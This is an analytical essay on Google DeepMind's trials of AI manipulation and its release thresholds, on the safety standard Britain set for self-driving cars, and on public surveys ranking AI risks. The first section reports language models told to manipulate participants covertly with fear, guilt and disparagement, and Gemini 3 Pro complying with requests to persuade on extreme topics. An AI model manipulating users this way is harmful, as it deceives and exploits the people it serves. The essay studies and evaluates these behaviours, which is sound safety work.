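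The ranking of topics depends heavily on the cards. The model told to manipulate strengthened the opinions of 59% of eligible people in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance, the reverse of the ranking by odds ratio. The odds ratio is highest in finance because the finance cards persuaded so few people. Those cards summarised the views of supposed analysts, while the health cards quoted supposed users of the supplements, some of them very enthusiastic. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually effective. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but it doesn't mean that people are hard to influence about their health.

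### India and the two Western countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in fewer than half. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their opinions but more likely to commit money. A company would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether they were more or less affected, depending on whether it measured only opinions or only payments.

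These comparisons pool people from the different conditions, so they show that Indian participants more often gave up part of their bonus, but not that the AI influenced them more than the cards did. The policies, funds and bonuses also differed between countries. For example, Indian participants might discuss replacing farm subsidies with cash payments, while British ones discussed tax breaks for private schools. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a British trial can predict how a model will affect Indian users, but they don't show whether those users need more protection.

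### Why more attempts did not mean more success

To count attempts at manipulation, the researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy studies for eight kinds of manipulative cue, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate.

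Yet these two versions had almost the same effect on people's political views. The first produced over three times as many manipulative replies, but 49% of opponents switched sides after talking to it, compared with 46% after talking to the second. This difference, like those in the other policy outcomes, was not statistically significant.

One likely reason is that ordinary arguments accounted for most of the persuasion. Both versions could make the same case for a policy, and even the manipulative one did so without any detected manipulative cue in about 70% of its replies. Some tactics may also have backfired. People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. If some tactics help and others hurt, the total number of attempts will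 be a poor predictor of the result.

These links between tactics and outcomes are only correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the model's instructions but not the tactics it used in each conversation. A model may use appeals to fear when a user is already resisting, in which case the appeals would seem to backfire even if they had no effect.

The count is also uncertain. The model that judged the replies was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on difficult ones. On a few of the difficult cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed even less with laypeople, so part of the problem is that people don't share a clear idea of what counts as manipulation. Errors like these can hide a real link between attempts and success.

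The instruction to manipulate did make a difference in health and finance. In health, 55% of people switched after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 41% for the version with only a covert goal. The model told to manipulate also strengthened more opinions in both areas. Because the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, they can't tell whether manipulative tactics caused these differences. The longer instructions may simply have made the model more engaging on health, where participants found it more knowledgeable and less repetitive.

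In the policy studies, participants rated the two versions almost equally helpful (4.24 and 4.25 out of 5), so a company that saw only those scores would have had no reason to suspect manipulation. Participants did rate the manipulative version slightly less balanced (3.50 compared with 3.70).

### Real people and simulated ones

Akbulut and colleagues also had language models play the participants. In these simulated conversations, the judge found cues in 64.5% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 22.3% of replies from the model with only a covert goal, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think the rates were higher because the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. The model's instructions may also have raised the rates, because the researchers could tell it to be more aggressive when no real person was at risk.

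Simulations ranked the two versions correctly, so they may be good enough to check whether a new model manipulates more than the last one. But they exaggerated how often manipulation happens, and they can't show whether anyone would have believed the model. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, which Gausen wrote on behalf of a team at the UK AI Security Institute, takes a similar view. The team values automated tests for regular checks but regards randomised trials with people as the best test of influence.

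### How the results reach a release decision

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out how the company checks its most advanced models for severe risks. It defines "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced such a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.

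The company also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each level to give itself time to prepare. If a model reaches the level itself, Google DeepMind must write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must agree before the public gets access. The results of the manipulation trials can therefore delay or block a model's public release.

Gemini 3 Pro passed the manipulation test described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The trial involved 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a model told to persuade them and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. Both models did better than the cards on most measures, and the company says the results "did not near alert thresholds".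 Because the capability level is about misuse, the decision depended mainly on whether the manipulation worked. In response to the more frequent attempts, the company promised only to keep monitoring and to explore further precautions.

The trial was too small to give much assurance that the new model was no more persuasive than the old one. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models, the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points. The comparison with the cards is more useful for this purpose, since several small improvements in a row would eventually show up in it.

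The trial was also narrow. It measured behaviour through donations and petitions, as the later policy studies did, and all participants were in the UK. The paper with the finance, health and Indian results appeared in March 2026, four months after the release report, and found much larger odds ratios in finance than in policy. The release report's chapter on manipulation gives no figure for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the finance results would have reached it.

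Passing this test is also weak evidence of what a model is willing to do. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people, even on topics such as radicalisation, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics. But Google DeepMind's own report describes an outside test with about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism, in which overtly harmful replies were rare. The two tests probably differed in their prompts and in what they counted as harmful. Kowal and colleagues measured attempts to persuade, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the capability level. However, a company can train a model to refuse such requests without waiting for proof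 that its arguments work.

### What changed in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. For models that reach this level, it raises the recommended protection to cover theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It doesn't recommend stronger protection, on the grounds that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

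The new version also introduces "tracked capability levels", which are meant to identify significant but less than severe risks. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models that might evade human control, but none covers manipulation. A model that helped fraudsters persuade thousands of people to hand over modest sums might therefore not reach any level, depending on what the company counts as severe.

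By October 2026, the manipulation assessment had grown from about three pages in the Gemini 3 Pro report to about 14 in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), with a separate section on independent testing. The Gemini 4 Argon report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation.

### A larger study, and a different choice by OpenAI

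The UK AI Security Institute helped run a much larger study of political persuasion, in which about 77,000 people talked to different AI models. Gausen reports that larger models were more persuasive, with the most advanced producing an increase of 12 to 16 percentage points, but that additional training could make small, openly available models just as persuasive. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the resulting paper, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, the amount of factual information in the model's replies mattered most, and tailoring the message to the individual had only a small effect.

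Both findings make a release gate harder to design. If further training can make a small model highly persuasive, a company that tests only its largest models before release will miss part of the risk, especially where anyone can download and modify a model. And if a model persuades mostly by presenting facts, it can be very influential without using manipulative cues. People ought to change their minds when they learn something relevant, so this influence isn't necessarily bad. It becomes a problem when someone has secretly chosen which facts the model presents, as in the covert-goal condition.

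OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction from Google. Its equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, used to track persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks, but OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

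OpenAI's approach directly addresses attempts to manipulate people, which Google's gate largely ignores. But rules about what a model may say don't measure how much it influences people, so OpenAI could fail to notice that a new model had become far more persuasive while following every rule. The two approaches work better together, and a trial with a few thousand people costs either company little.

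### Small stakes and a self-set threshold

The most obvious objection to the trials is that little was at stake. People may be much easier to sway about a fund they have just heard of than about their pension. Some of the supposedly harmful choices also weren't harmful. In the finance task, the extra dollar could double, stay the same or lose half its value. Someone who thought these outcomes equally likely would expect to gain about 17 cents by investing it. Participants also staked the dollar on their own final allocation, so someone who rejected the model's advice could still count as influenced if the conversation made them more confident.

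Paid participants may differ from ordinary users, but it's unclear whether this makes the measured effects larger or smaller. They had a reason to finish the conversation, and in the policy studies they weren't allowed to leave the browser window to check what the model told them. A person at home could close the chat or ask a friend. But a real manipulator could use weeks of conversation, a familiar voice and knowledge of the victim's life. The trials can't show whether the effects last, because the researchers had to reveal the deception immediately.

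Researchers can't ethically run the most informative experiment, which would be to try to talk people out of their savings. Someone therefore has to judge what a change of opinion about an invented fund implies about severe harm in the real world. King accepts that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and says the company is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations. One option is to study people who have already lost money to a fraudster who used a chatbot, if they agree to share the messages.

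This reliance on judgement makes it more worrying that Google DeepMind sets its own threshold. Under version 3.1, when a model reaches an alert threshold but the company considers the risk acceptable and the critical level distant, its response may include moving the threshold. That can be reasonable, because a first guess in a new field may be too low. But the company also profits from the release, and outsiders who never see the threshold can't tell whether it was moved to correct a mistake or because moving it was convenient.

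The choice of cards matters as much as the threshold. If the threshold were an odds ratio of 4 for strengthened opinions, Gemini 3 Pro would exceed it in finance, with 4.76, when told to manipulate. But if the finance cards had been as convincing as the health cards, the model's same effect on participants would have produced an odds ratio of about 0.7, well below the threshold.

Google DeepMind could remove much of this doubt by publishing the threshold and the cards before each trial, and by testing every topic and region where it expects heavy use. It should also report the raw percentage of people who changed their minds, and include a group that gets no arguments. The company has already released the materials needed to repeat its experiments, so the UK AI Security Institute or another outside body could run them on the next Gemini model and apply its own threshold.

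## How safe self-driving cars must be: public tolerance and a legal standard

Google DeepMind chose its own threshold for manipulation, but Parliament set the minimum for self-driving cars in Britain, which must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Surveys suggest that many people want them to be safer than that, often several times safer than human drivers, but the multiple depends heavily on how researchers ask. It would also take over a billion miles of driving to show that a car is five times less likely to kill someone than a human driver is. The British government has used evidence from the public mainly to decide how to describe the standard, and much less to decide how high to set it.

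### Watching what people tolerate, or asking them

In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, Starr (1969) tried to use the risks society already lives with to infer how much risk it accepts. This revealed-preference method assumes that accident records show consistent patterns, that the preferences behind them last long enough to guide future decisions, and that society has found an acceptable balance of risk and benefit through trial and error.

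Starr found that people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. The acceptable risk also seemed to grow with the third power of the benefit, so that twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed the same data and got very different curves. In their analysis, twice the benefit justified about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and more than 60 times the risk for involuntary ones, though the involuntary curve had only three usable data points.

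Accident records also can't show whether people knew the risks or had much choice. Otway and Cohen point out that American car travel grew about sevenfold while disposable incomes grew about fourfold. People may have driven more because they could afford a car, without judging the risk acceptable.

In a 1978 study, Fischhoff and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands how much safer each of 30 activities and technologies would have to become to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. This expressed-preference method assumes that people have a fairly stable view of acceptable risk and can put a number on it. The participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, which largely reduced to two dimensions. One was dread, which is highest for risks that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level.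 The other was how new and poorly understood the risk seemed.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans. Dread mattered more than it had in 1978, and it was more closely tied to lacking control over a risk and not having chosen it. This is likely to make the risks of self-driving cars harder to accept, since passengers give up control and pedestrians never agreed to share the road with them.

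The participants also said that ordinary motor vehicles would have to be about five to eight times safer to be acceptable, though most people still drive or ride in them. People who want self-driving cars to be five times safer than today's cars may therefore be asking no more of them than of any other car.

Some other answers are hard to take literally. Participants rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items but found their current risk acceptable, while they wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer. These averages come from groups of 33 and 42 people. In a group of 33, one person who answered "a million times safer" instead of "acceptable" would raise the average by about 50%, even with the type of average used, which limits the effect of extreme answers.

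Commercial aviation is a more encouraging example for makers of self-driving cars. Participants dreaded it more than driving and felt they had less control over it, but on average they thought it could be slightly riskier and still be acceptable. Aviation's long safety record may have reassured them.

### Four or five times safer than what?

The two methods give very different answers about how safe self-driving cars must be. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, explain that by the standard of revealed preferences, these cars would be acceptable once they were as safe as human drivers are now, because they are expected to bring at least the same benefits. When researchers ask people directly, people demand that the cars be safer than that.

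The best-known estimate comes from a survey of 499 people in China by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* They didn't ask anyone to name a multiple. Some participants considered ordinary cars and others self-driving ones, and everyone said whether they would accept various levels of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers then fitted a curve for each type of car, showing what share of people accepted each level of risk, and calculated

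safety factor = risk that a given share accept from human drivers ÷ risk that the same share accept from self-driving cars

A later survey used the same method in South Korea. The table shows the risk of death that half of the participants would accept in each country.

| | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from human drivers (deaths per million people a year) | 2.1 | 10 |
| Accepted from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |
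| Actual road deaths | 188 | 85 |
| Safety factor compared with the accepted human risk | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Safety factor compared with actual road deaths | 376 | 39 |

The safety factor for deaths, averaged over different shares of the population, was 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea. For injuries it was lower, at 2.4 and 4.0. The claim that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers comes from these figures.

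But that claim compares the risk people would accept from self-driving cars with the risk they would accept from human drivers. Compared with the number of people who actually die on the roads, half of the Korean participants wanted self-driving cars to be about 39 times safer, and half of the Chinese participants wanted them to be 376 times safer. A regulator who took the public's demand to be "four to five times safer than today's drivers" would therefore be misreading the survey. The larger figures are poor targets too, because the Chinese participants' answers also imply that ordinary driving in China is about 90 times too dangerous. The ratio between the accepted risks for the two types of car is more trustworthy than either risk level alone, since any difficulty people have with tiny probabilities should affect their answers about both.

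Liu, Wang and Vincent also tested why people are stricter with machines. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding in either a human-driven or a self-driving taxi, and told them it was as safe as the average human driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving taxi, which the researchers attributed to lower trust, not greater fear. Lack of control is an unlikely explanation because the students were passengers in both cases. The trust explanation remains uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned the type of taxi but not how much the students trusted it.

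Some students may not have believed that the self-driving car was as safe as they had been told. If so, they wanted extra safety partly to allow for that doubt, and convincing evidence could reduce their demand without any change to the car.

### What people compare the car with

People seemed much less demanding in a British survey. In December 2024 the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people whether they would use a self-driving car at different levels of safety. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that 3.7% would use one slightly less safe than a competent and careful human driver, 36.8% would use one as safe, and 56.5% would use one slightly safer. About three in four would use one that was much safer.

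So "slightly safer" was enough for a majority, who did not need the cars to be four or five times safer. In a second survey, support for introducing the cars widely almost doubled if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. The British respondents were judging a specific car or benefit, whereas those in the Chinese and Korean surveys were judging which numbers of deaths they could accept, and few people find any number easy to accept. The British questions are probably the better guide to whether people would ride in the cars, but they are a weaker guide to what people think the law should require.

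Many people also don't know how dangerous the roads are. In the first British survey, 92% underestimated how many people had been killed or seriously injured in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, but the official figure was 29,711. Someone who believes the average guess and wants five times fewer casualties is imagining about 2,300 a year, which is 13 times fewer than the official figure.

Drivers' opinions of their own driving distort the comparison further. Most people consider themselves above-average drivers and tolerate more risk when they feel in control, according to a 1985 article, *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*. Suppose an average driver believes their crash risk is half the average. A self-driving car with half the average risk would seem no safer to this driver than their own driving, although switching would halve their risk. To seem twice as safe as their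 own driving, the car would have to be four times as safe as the average driver.

People who don't drive can't make that comparison, and they may see other people's driving differently. In public workshops for the British government, most drivers thought that the majority of UK drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed. A survey meant to inform a safety standard should therefore include both groups, say exactly which driver the car is compared with, and give the real number of casualties first.

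### How Britain chose "careful and competent"

The British standard took several years to develop. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), two law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, consulted on three options for how safe a self-driving car should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In January 2022 the commissions recommended that the government publish a standard and left ministers to choose which one.

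The government proposed "competent and careful" as the safety standard for self-driving cars. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet even this one. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages don't show what the public as a whole thought.

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, as the law firm CMS notes in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when deciding whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The principles must aim for safer roads overall and for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, though the government may set a higher standard.

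The government published a draft statement on 17 June 2026. It sets the standard at the minimum and lists ten principles, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and interacting safely with pedestrians and cyclists. The consultation closed on 9 September. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027.

### What the workshops changed

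The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops the department commissioned with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, three for drivers and three for non-drivers. Participants discussed road casualties, questioned an expert and judged how a careful and competent driver would handle various situations. The share of those surveyed who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards.

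Much of this increase probably came from the explanation participants received. Many had at first thought the phrase meant ordinary driving, and accepted it only once they understood it meant something better than average. The organisers had shown them a chart that presented it as a "golden standard". The research report recommends that the criteria describe the benchmark as equivalent to only the very best drivers.

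The draft statement promises less than that, because it sets the standard at careful and competent drivers without comparing them with average ones. The accompanying consultation paper explains that they are better than average, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless, but it doesn't say how much better. A car that drove like an ordinary sober and attentive person could meet this description without coming close to the best drivers. The 72.6% may therefore have supported a stricter standard than the government has proposed. There were also too few participants for the figure to be an estimate of national opinion.

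The workshops influenced the form of the standard. Participants found it much easier to describe good driving than to name an acceptable casualty rate, and the draft defines the standard in terms of driving behaviour. Responses to an earlier call for evidence and the practice of driving examiners also supported this choice.

The department acknowledged DG Cities' finding that a higher safety standard could significantly increase public support. It decided against one because nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, draft international rules also use "competent and careful", and extra requirements could delay the cars and their benefits. These arguments are reasonable, but they concern practicality and delay rather than what the public will tolerate. Workshop participants mainly judged whether the proposed benchmark was reasonable, not which level of safety they would choose, so their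 answers could hardly have changed the decision.

Participants were clearest about who should check the cars. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose data on real crashes and injuries. Nobody suggested that companies should set their own standards. The taxi experiment suggests that distrust explains much of the demand for extra safety. If so, independent checks may increase acceptance more than a stricter standard that companies verify themselves.

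### How many miles would prove it

Some participants and respondents wanted a numerical target, such as requiring self-driving cars to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected the idea, partly because British trials will be too small to show whether a car has met such a target.

In the United States, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The company needs enough miles for this chance to fall to 5% at the human rate:

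e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

To show that the cars are five times safer, the company has to rule out a death rate one-fifth as high, which takes five times as many miles. Any death increases the number of miles required.

| Deaths during the test | Miles to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles to show a rate five times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.4 billion |
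| 1 | 435 million | 2.2 billion |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.9 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take five and a half years to reach 275 million miles, and more than 27 years to reach 1.4 billion. During that time the company would update its software repeatedly, and after each major update it would be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

Good cars can also fail the test. A car that is exactly five times safer than human drivers would cause three deaths on average in 1.4 billion miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of finishing the test without a death. Even in the easier test of 275 million miles, it would have a 45% chance of causing at least one. A regulator that required this kind of proof before allowing cars on the road would keep out many that deserved to pass.

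Less serious crashes are more common, so researchers can use them to judge sooner whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025. The Department for Transport cites the company's peer-reviewed finding that its cars had 85% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A separate study of insurance claims, which used data from Waymo, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

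An 85% reduction means the cars were almost seven times safer on this measure, which is more than respondents to the Chinese and Korean surveys seem to demand. But the comparison is with human drivers in general, not careful and competent ones. It also covers only one company on American roads, and the figures are nearly two years old. They are weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, with a 54% chance of causing none. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but a rare software fault could cause fatal crashes that the injury figures wouldn't predict.

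RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, warned the government that overall comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers can mask important differences. For example, a fleet could reduce injuries among passengers while increasing them among cyclists, who never chose to use the cars. The draft principles say that self-driving cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group.

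### Whether waiting costs lives

Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 that governments should consider allowing self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than the average driver. They reasoned that more people would then use the cars sooner, the cars would improve with experience, and more lives would be saved in the long run. Liu, Wang and Vincent reply that this could backfire, because the cars would still cause many crashes and people might overreact and refuse to use them.

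Both arguments depend on numbers that nobody knows. If a country had 30,000 road deaths a year and self-driving cars could take over a fifth of all driving, cars 10% safer than human drivers would save 600 lives a year. If the government waited ten years for cars that are five times safer, it would lose the 6,000 lives that the earlier cars would have saved.

Now suppose the government allows the early cars, and near the end of the ten years a terrible crash leads to a ban. The ban keeps the much safer cars off the road too, which costs 4,800 lives a year. If it lasts 15 months after those cars become available, it cancels everything the early cars gained. More generally, early release saves lives on average only if

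chance of a ban × years that it delays the safer cars < 1.25

A 25% chance of a five-year delay would make the two policies equal. But if the early cars were 30% safer instead of 10%, the limit would rise from 1.25 years to 3.75, so the case for waiting weakens quickly as the cars improve. The example leaves out the faster improvement that Kalra and Groves expect from early use, which would favour early release.

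Even a government that cares only about saving lives therefore has reason to consider public attitudes, because they affect the chance of a backlash. But the surveys don't measure that chance. Most respondents had never used a self-driving car, and they were asked what they would accept, not how they would react to a fatal crash. Experience with the cars could make people less tolerant or more. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing its mistakes, even when its forecasts were better than theirs. But participants in the British workshops expected to need less proof once they were used to the cars, and one compared this with the trust people have in planes.

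Researchers could better measure public tolerance in cities that introduce driverless taxis. They could survey the same residents before the service starts, after a year of using it or living alongside it, and again after a serious crash, and compare them with residents of a similar city without the service. The surveys should include pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers. Researchers should also check whether people stop riding after a crash or only say they will.

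A government can take a middle course between one strict test and unrestricted release by starting with a small fleet and letting it grow only if it meets numerical limits for injury crashes. Starting small limits the harm if the cars turn out to be worse than expected. Future Transport-News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* reports that Britain began a pilot programme in May 2026, and the Act already requires ministers to report every year on how safely the authorised cars are driving. The trade body techUK argues that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be largely ineffective until self-driving cars are as widespread as human-driven ones. That is too pessimistic for injuries, since Waymo's record was already informative after 56.7 million miles, but it is a fair warning about deaths.

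## Asking the public which AI risks come first

The British government asked people about one kind of machine and one kind of harm, but AI companies have to decide which of many risks to work on first. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about AI risks in an exercise whose results OpenAI had agreed to consider. They put relying too much on poorly understood technology at the top and people becoming too attached to chatbots near the bottom, although attachment was one of OpenAI's most serious problems two years later. Larger surveys since then have produced conflicting results about which risks matter most, largely because they used different methods and sampled different people.

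### How participants ranked 136 statements

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public a say over new technology, describes the exercise in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The project recruited a sample that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, and told participants that the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies. OpenAI was the "committed audience", meaning it would consider the findings and respond to them but had not promised to follow them.

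Participants voted on what they most wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". A website showed them two statements at a time, and they chose the one they preferred. They could also submit their own statements for others to vote on. After moderation, the pool held 92 statements by the organisers and 44 by participants. Each statement's score reflects how often it won, so a score of 67 means it won roughly two-thirds of its pairings. Choosing between two statements is much easier than putting 136 in order, and it prevents people from calling everything important.

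| Rank | What participants could choose to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand the models and don't over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| 4 | AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
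| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| 132 | People don't get overly attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| 133 | The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | Governments regulate AI models like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 135 | AI models are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| 136 | Regulations and disclaimers disappear and AI can "run wild" | 20 |

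Participants wrote all of the top five statements, although they contributed only a third of the pool. If authorship made no difference, this would happen about one time in 330. The organisers had tried to cover the field but missed the statements people found most convincing, which is a good reason to let participants add to the list.

But the winning statements were also very broad. Almost everyone agrees that AI should help people, while each specific danger competes with the others. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any single risk. That may be true, but the governance statements may have won partly because they were so general.

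The moderators also removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". The exercise could therefore rank ways of making AI safer, but it couldn't show how many participants would have preferred no AI.

### Whether over-reliance really came first

The top statement combined a wish to understand AI with a worry about over-relying on it, so voters could not support one half without the other. The organisers sorted all the statements into 15 groups, and "understanding" had the second-highest average score. "Cognitive impact", which covers effects on abilities such as critical thinking, came 12th, and wellbeing 13th. So the statement may have won mainly because people want to know how AI works.

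A later discussion between six participants and OpenAI gives stronger evidence about over-reliance. One woman who used ChatGPT daily feared that people would stop forming their own opinions, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap". She compared AI to GPS, which has made people less used to remembering routes. But the six had volunteered for the discussion, so their comments can help explain the worry but can't show how common it is.

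The low score for the statement about repeating what users agree with is almost impossible to interpret. The statement seems to be missing the word "not", so people may have voted against it because they disliked sycophancy.

The statement about attachment was clear, but it lost most of its pairings. People who chose the alternative may still have thought attachment was harmful. Their votes measure how many people prefer a statement, not how badly the harm affects those who suffer it. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week. Even if everyone in a sample of 1,000 used ChatGPT, it would probably include only one or two such people.

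### What OpenAI did afterwards

The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies and researchers build tests for over-reliance, which it defined as taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's output uncritically, and neglecting other sources of information. One proposed test would compare how often people believe a false claim when it comes from a chatbot and when it comes from a person. The project also called for long-term studies of whether people lose skills, for monitoring of AI systems after release, and for companies to share data on how people use their systems.

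In its published response, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed "more thorough evaluation" and noted that it had discussed the problem when it released GPT-4. It did not set a deadline or commit to building a particular test.

Some of OpenAI's later work resembles the recommendations, though it's unclear how much the exercise contributed. The company measured emotional dependence in its 2025 trial with MIT and added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests that October. But those tests grade the chatbot's replies, so they can't show whether users accept wrong answers or stop thinking for themselves, as people in the discussion feared. Anthropic's count of conversations in which users hand over their judgement comes closer to measuring this, but Anthropic wasn't the company that had committed to hearing the recommendations.

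A different recommendation, that companies create regular forums for public input, has the clearest successor. OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team out of a grant programme for experiments in democratic input. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and a fuller consultation followed in August 2025.

### Asking about replies instead of risks

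For that consultation, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the company's rules, the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate support for the rules, because the model had learned from data on human preferences and its rankings might have matched people's regardless of the rules. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

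OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into changes to the Model Spec and set others aside. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI accepted a change allowing political content for a broad audience but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica. OpenAI explains that participants judged each reply in isolation. A message tailored to one voter may look harmless even if millions of such messages could distort an election. Participants also did not have to weigh allowing erotica against children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance.

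These are good reasons for caution, and they reflect a general weakness of asking people to rate single replies. But OpenAI alone decided which preferences to override, and it did not check the final proposals with the participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) has since released OpenAI data that pair people's rankings with the criteria behind them, which outsiders can use to check how the company interprets public opinion.

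An earlier project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), went further by training a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed its tasks equally well, so public input can shape a model without making it less capable. But both projects were about how a model should behave, which is easier to illustrate with examples than which dangers a company should investigate first.

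### What 81,000 Claude users worried about

Anthropic asked more directly about worries in December 2025, when it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude. In all, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 26.7% raised unreliability, such as invented facts, and 22.3% raised jobs and the economy. Fewer worried about losing the ability to think for themselves (16.3%), sycophancy (10.8%) or existential risks, such as AI escaping human control (6.7%). About as many people complained that AI was too restricted (11.7%) as worried about sycophancy.

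The interviews are especially useful because Claude also classified whether people had seen a harm themselves or only expected it.

| Harm | Share who discussed it | Had seen it | Expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 37% | 29% | 8% |
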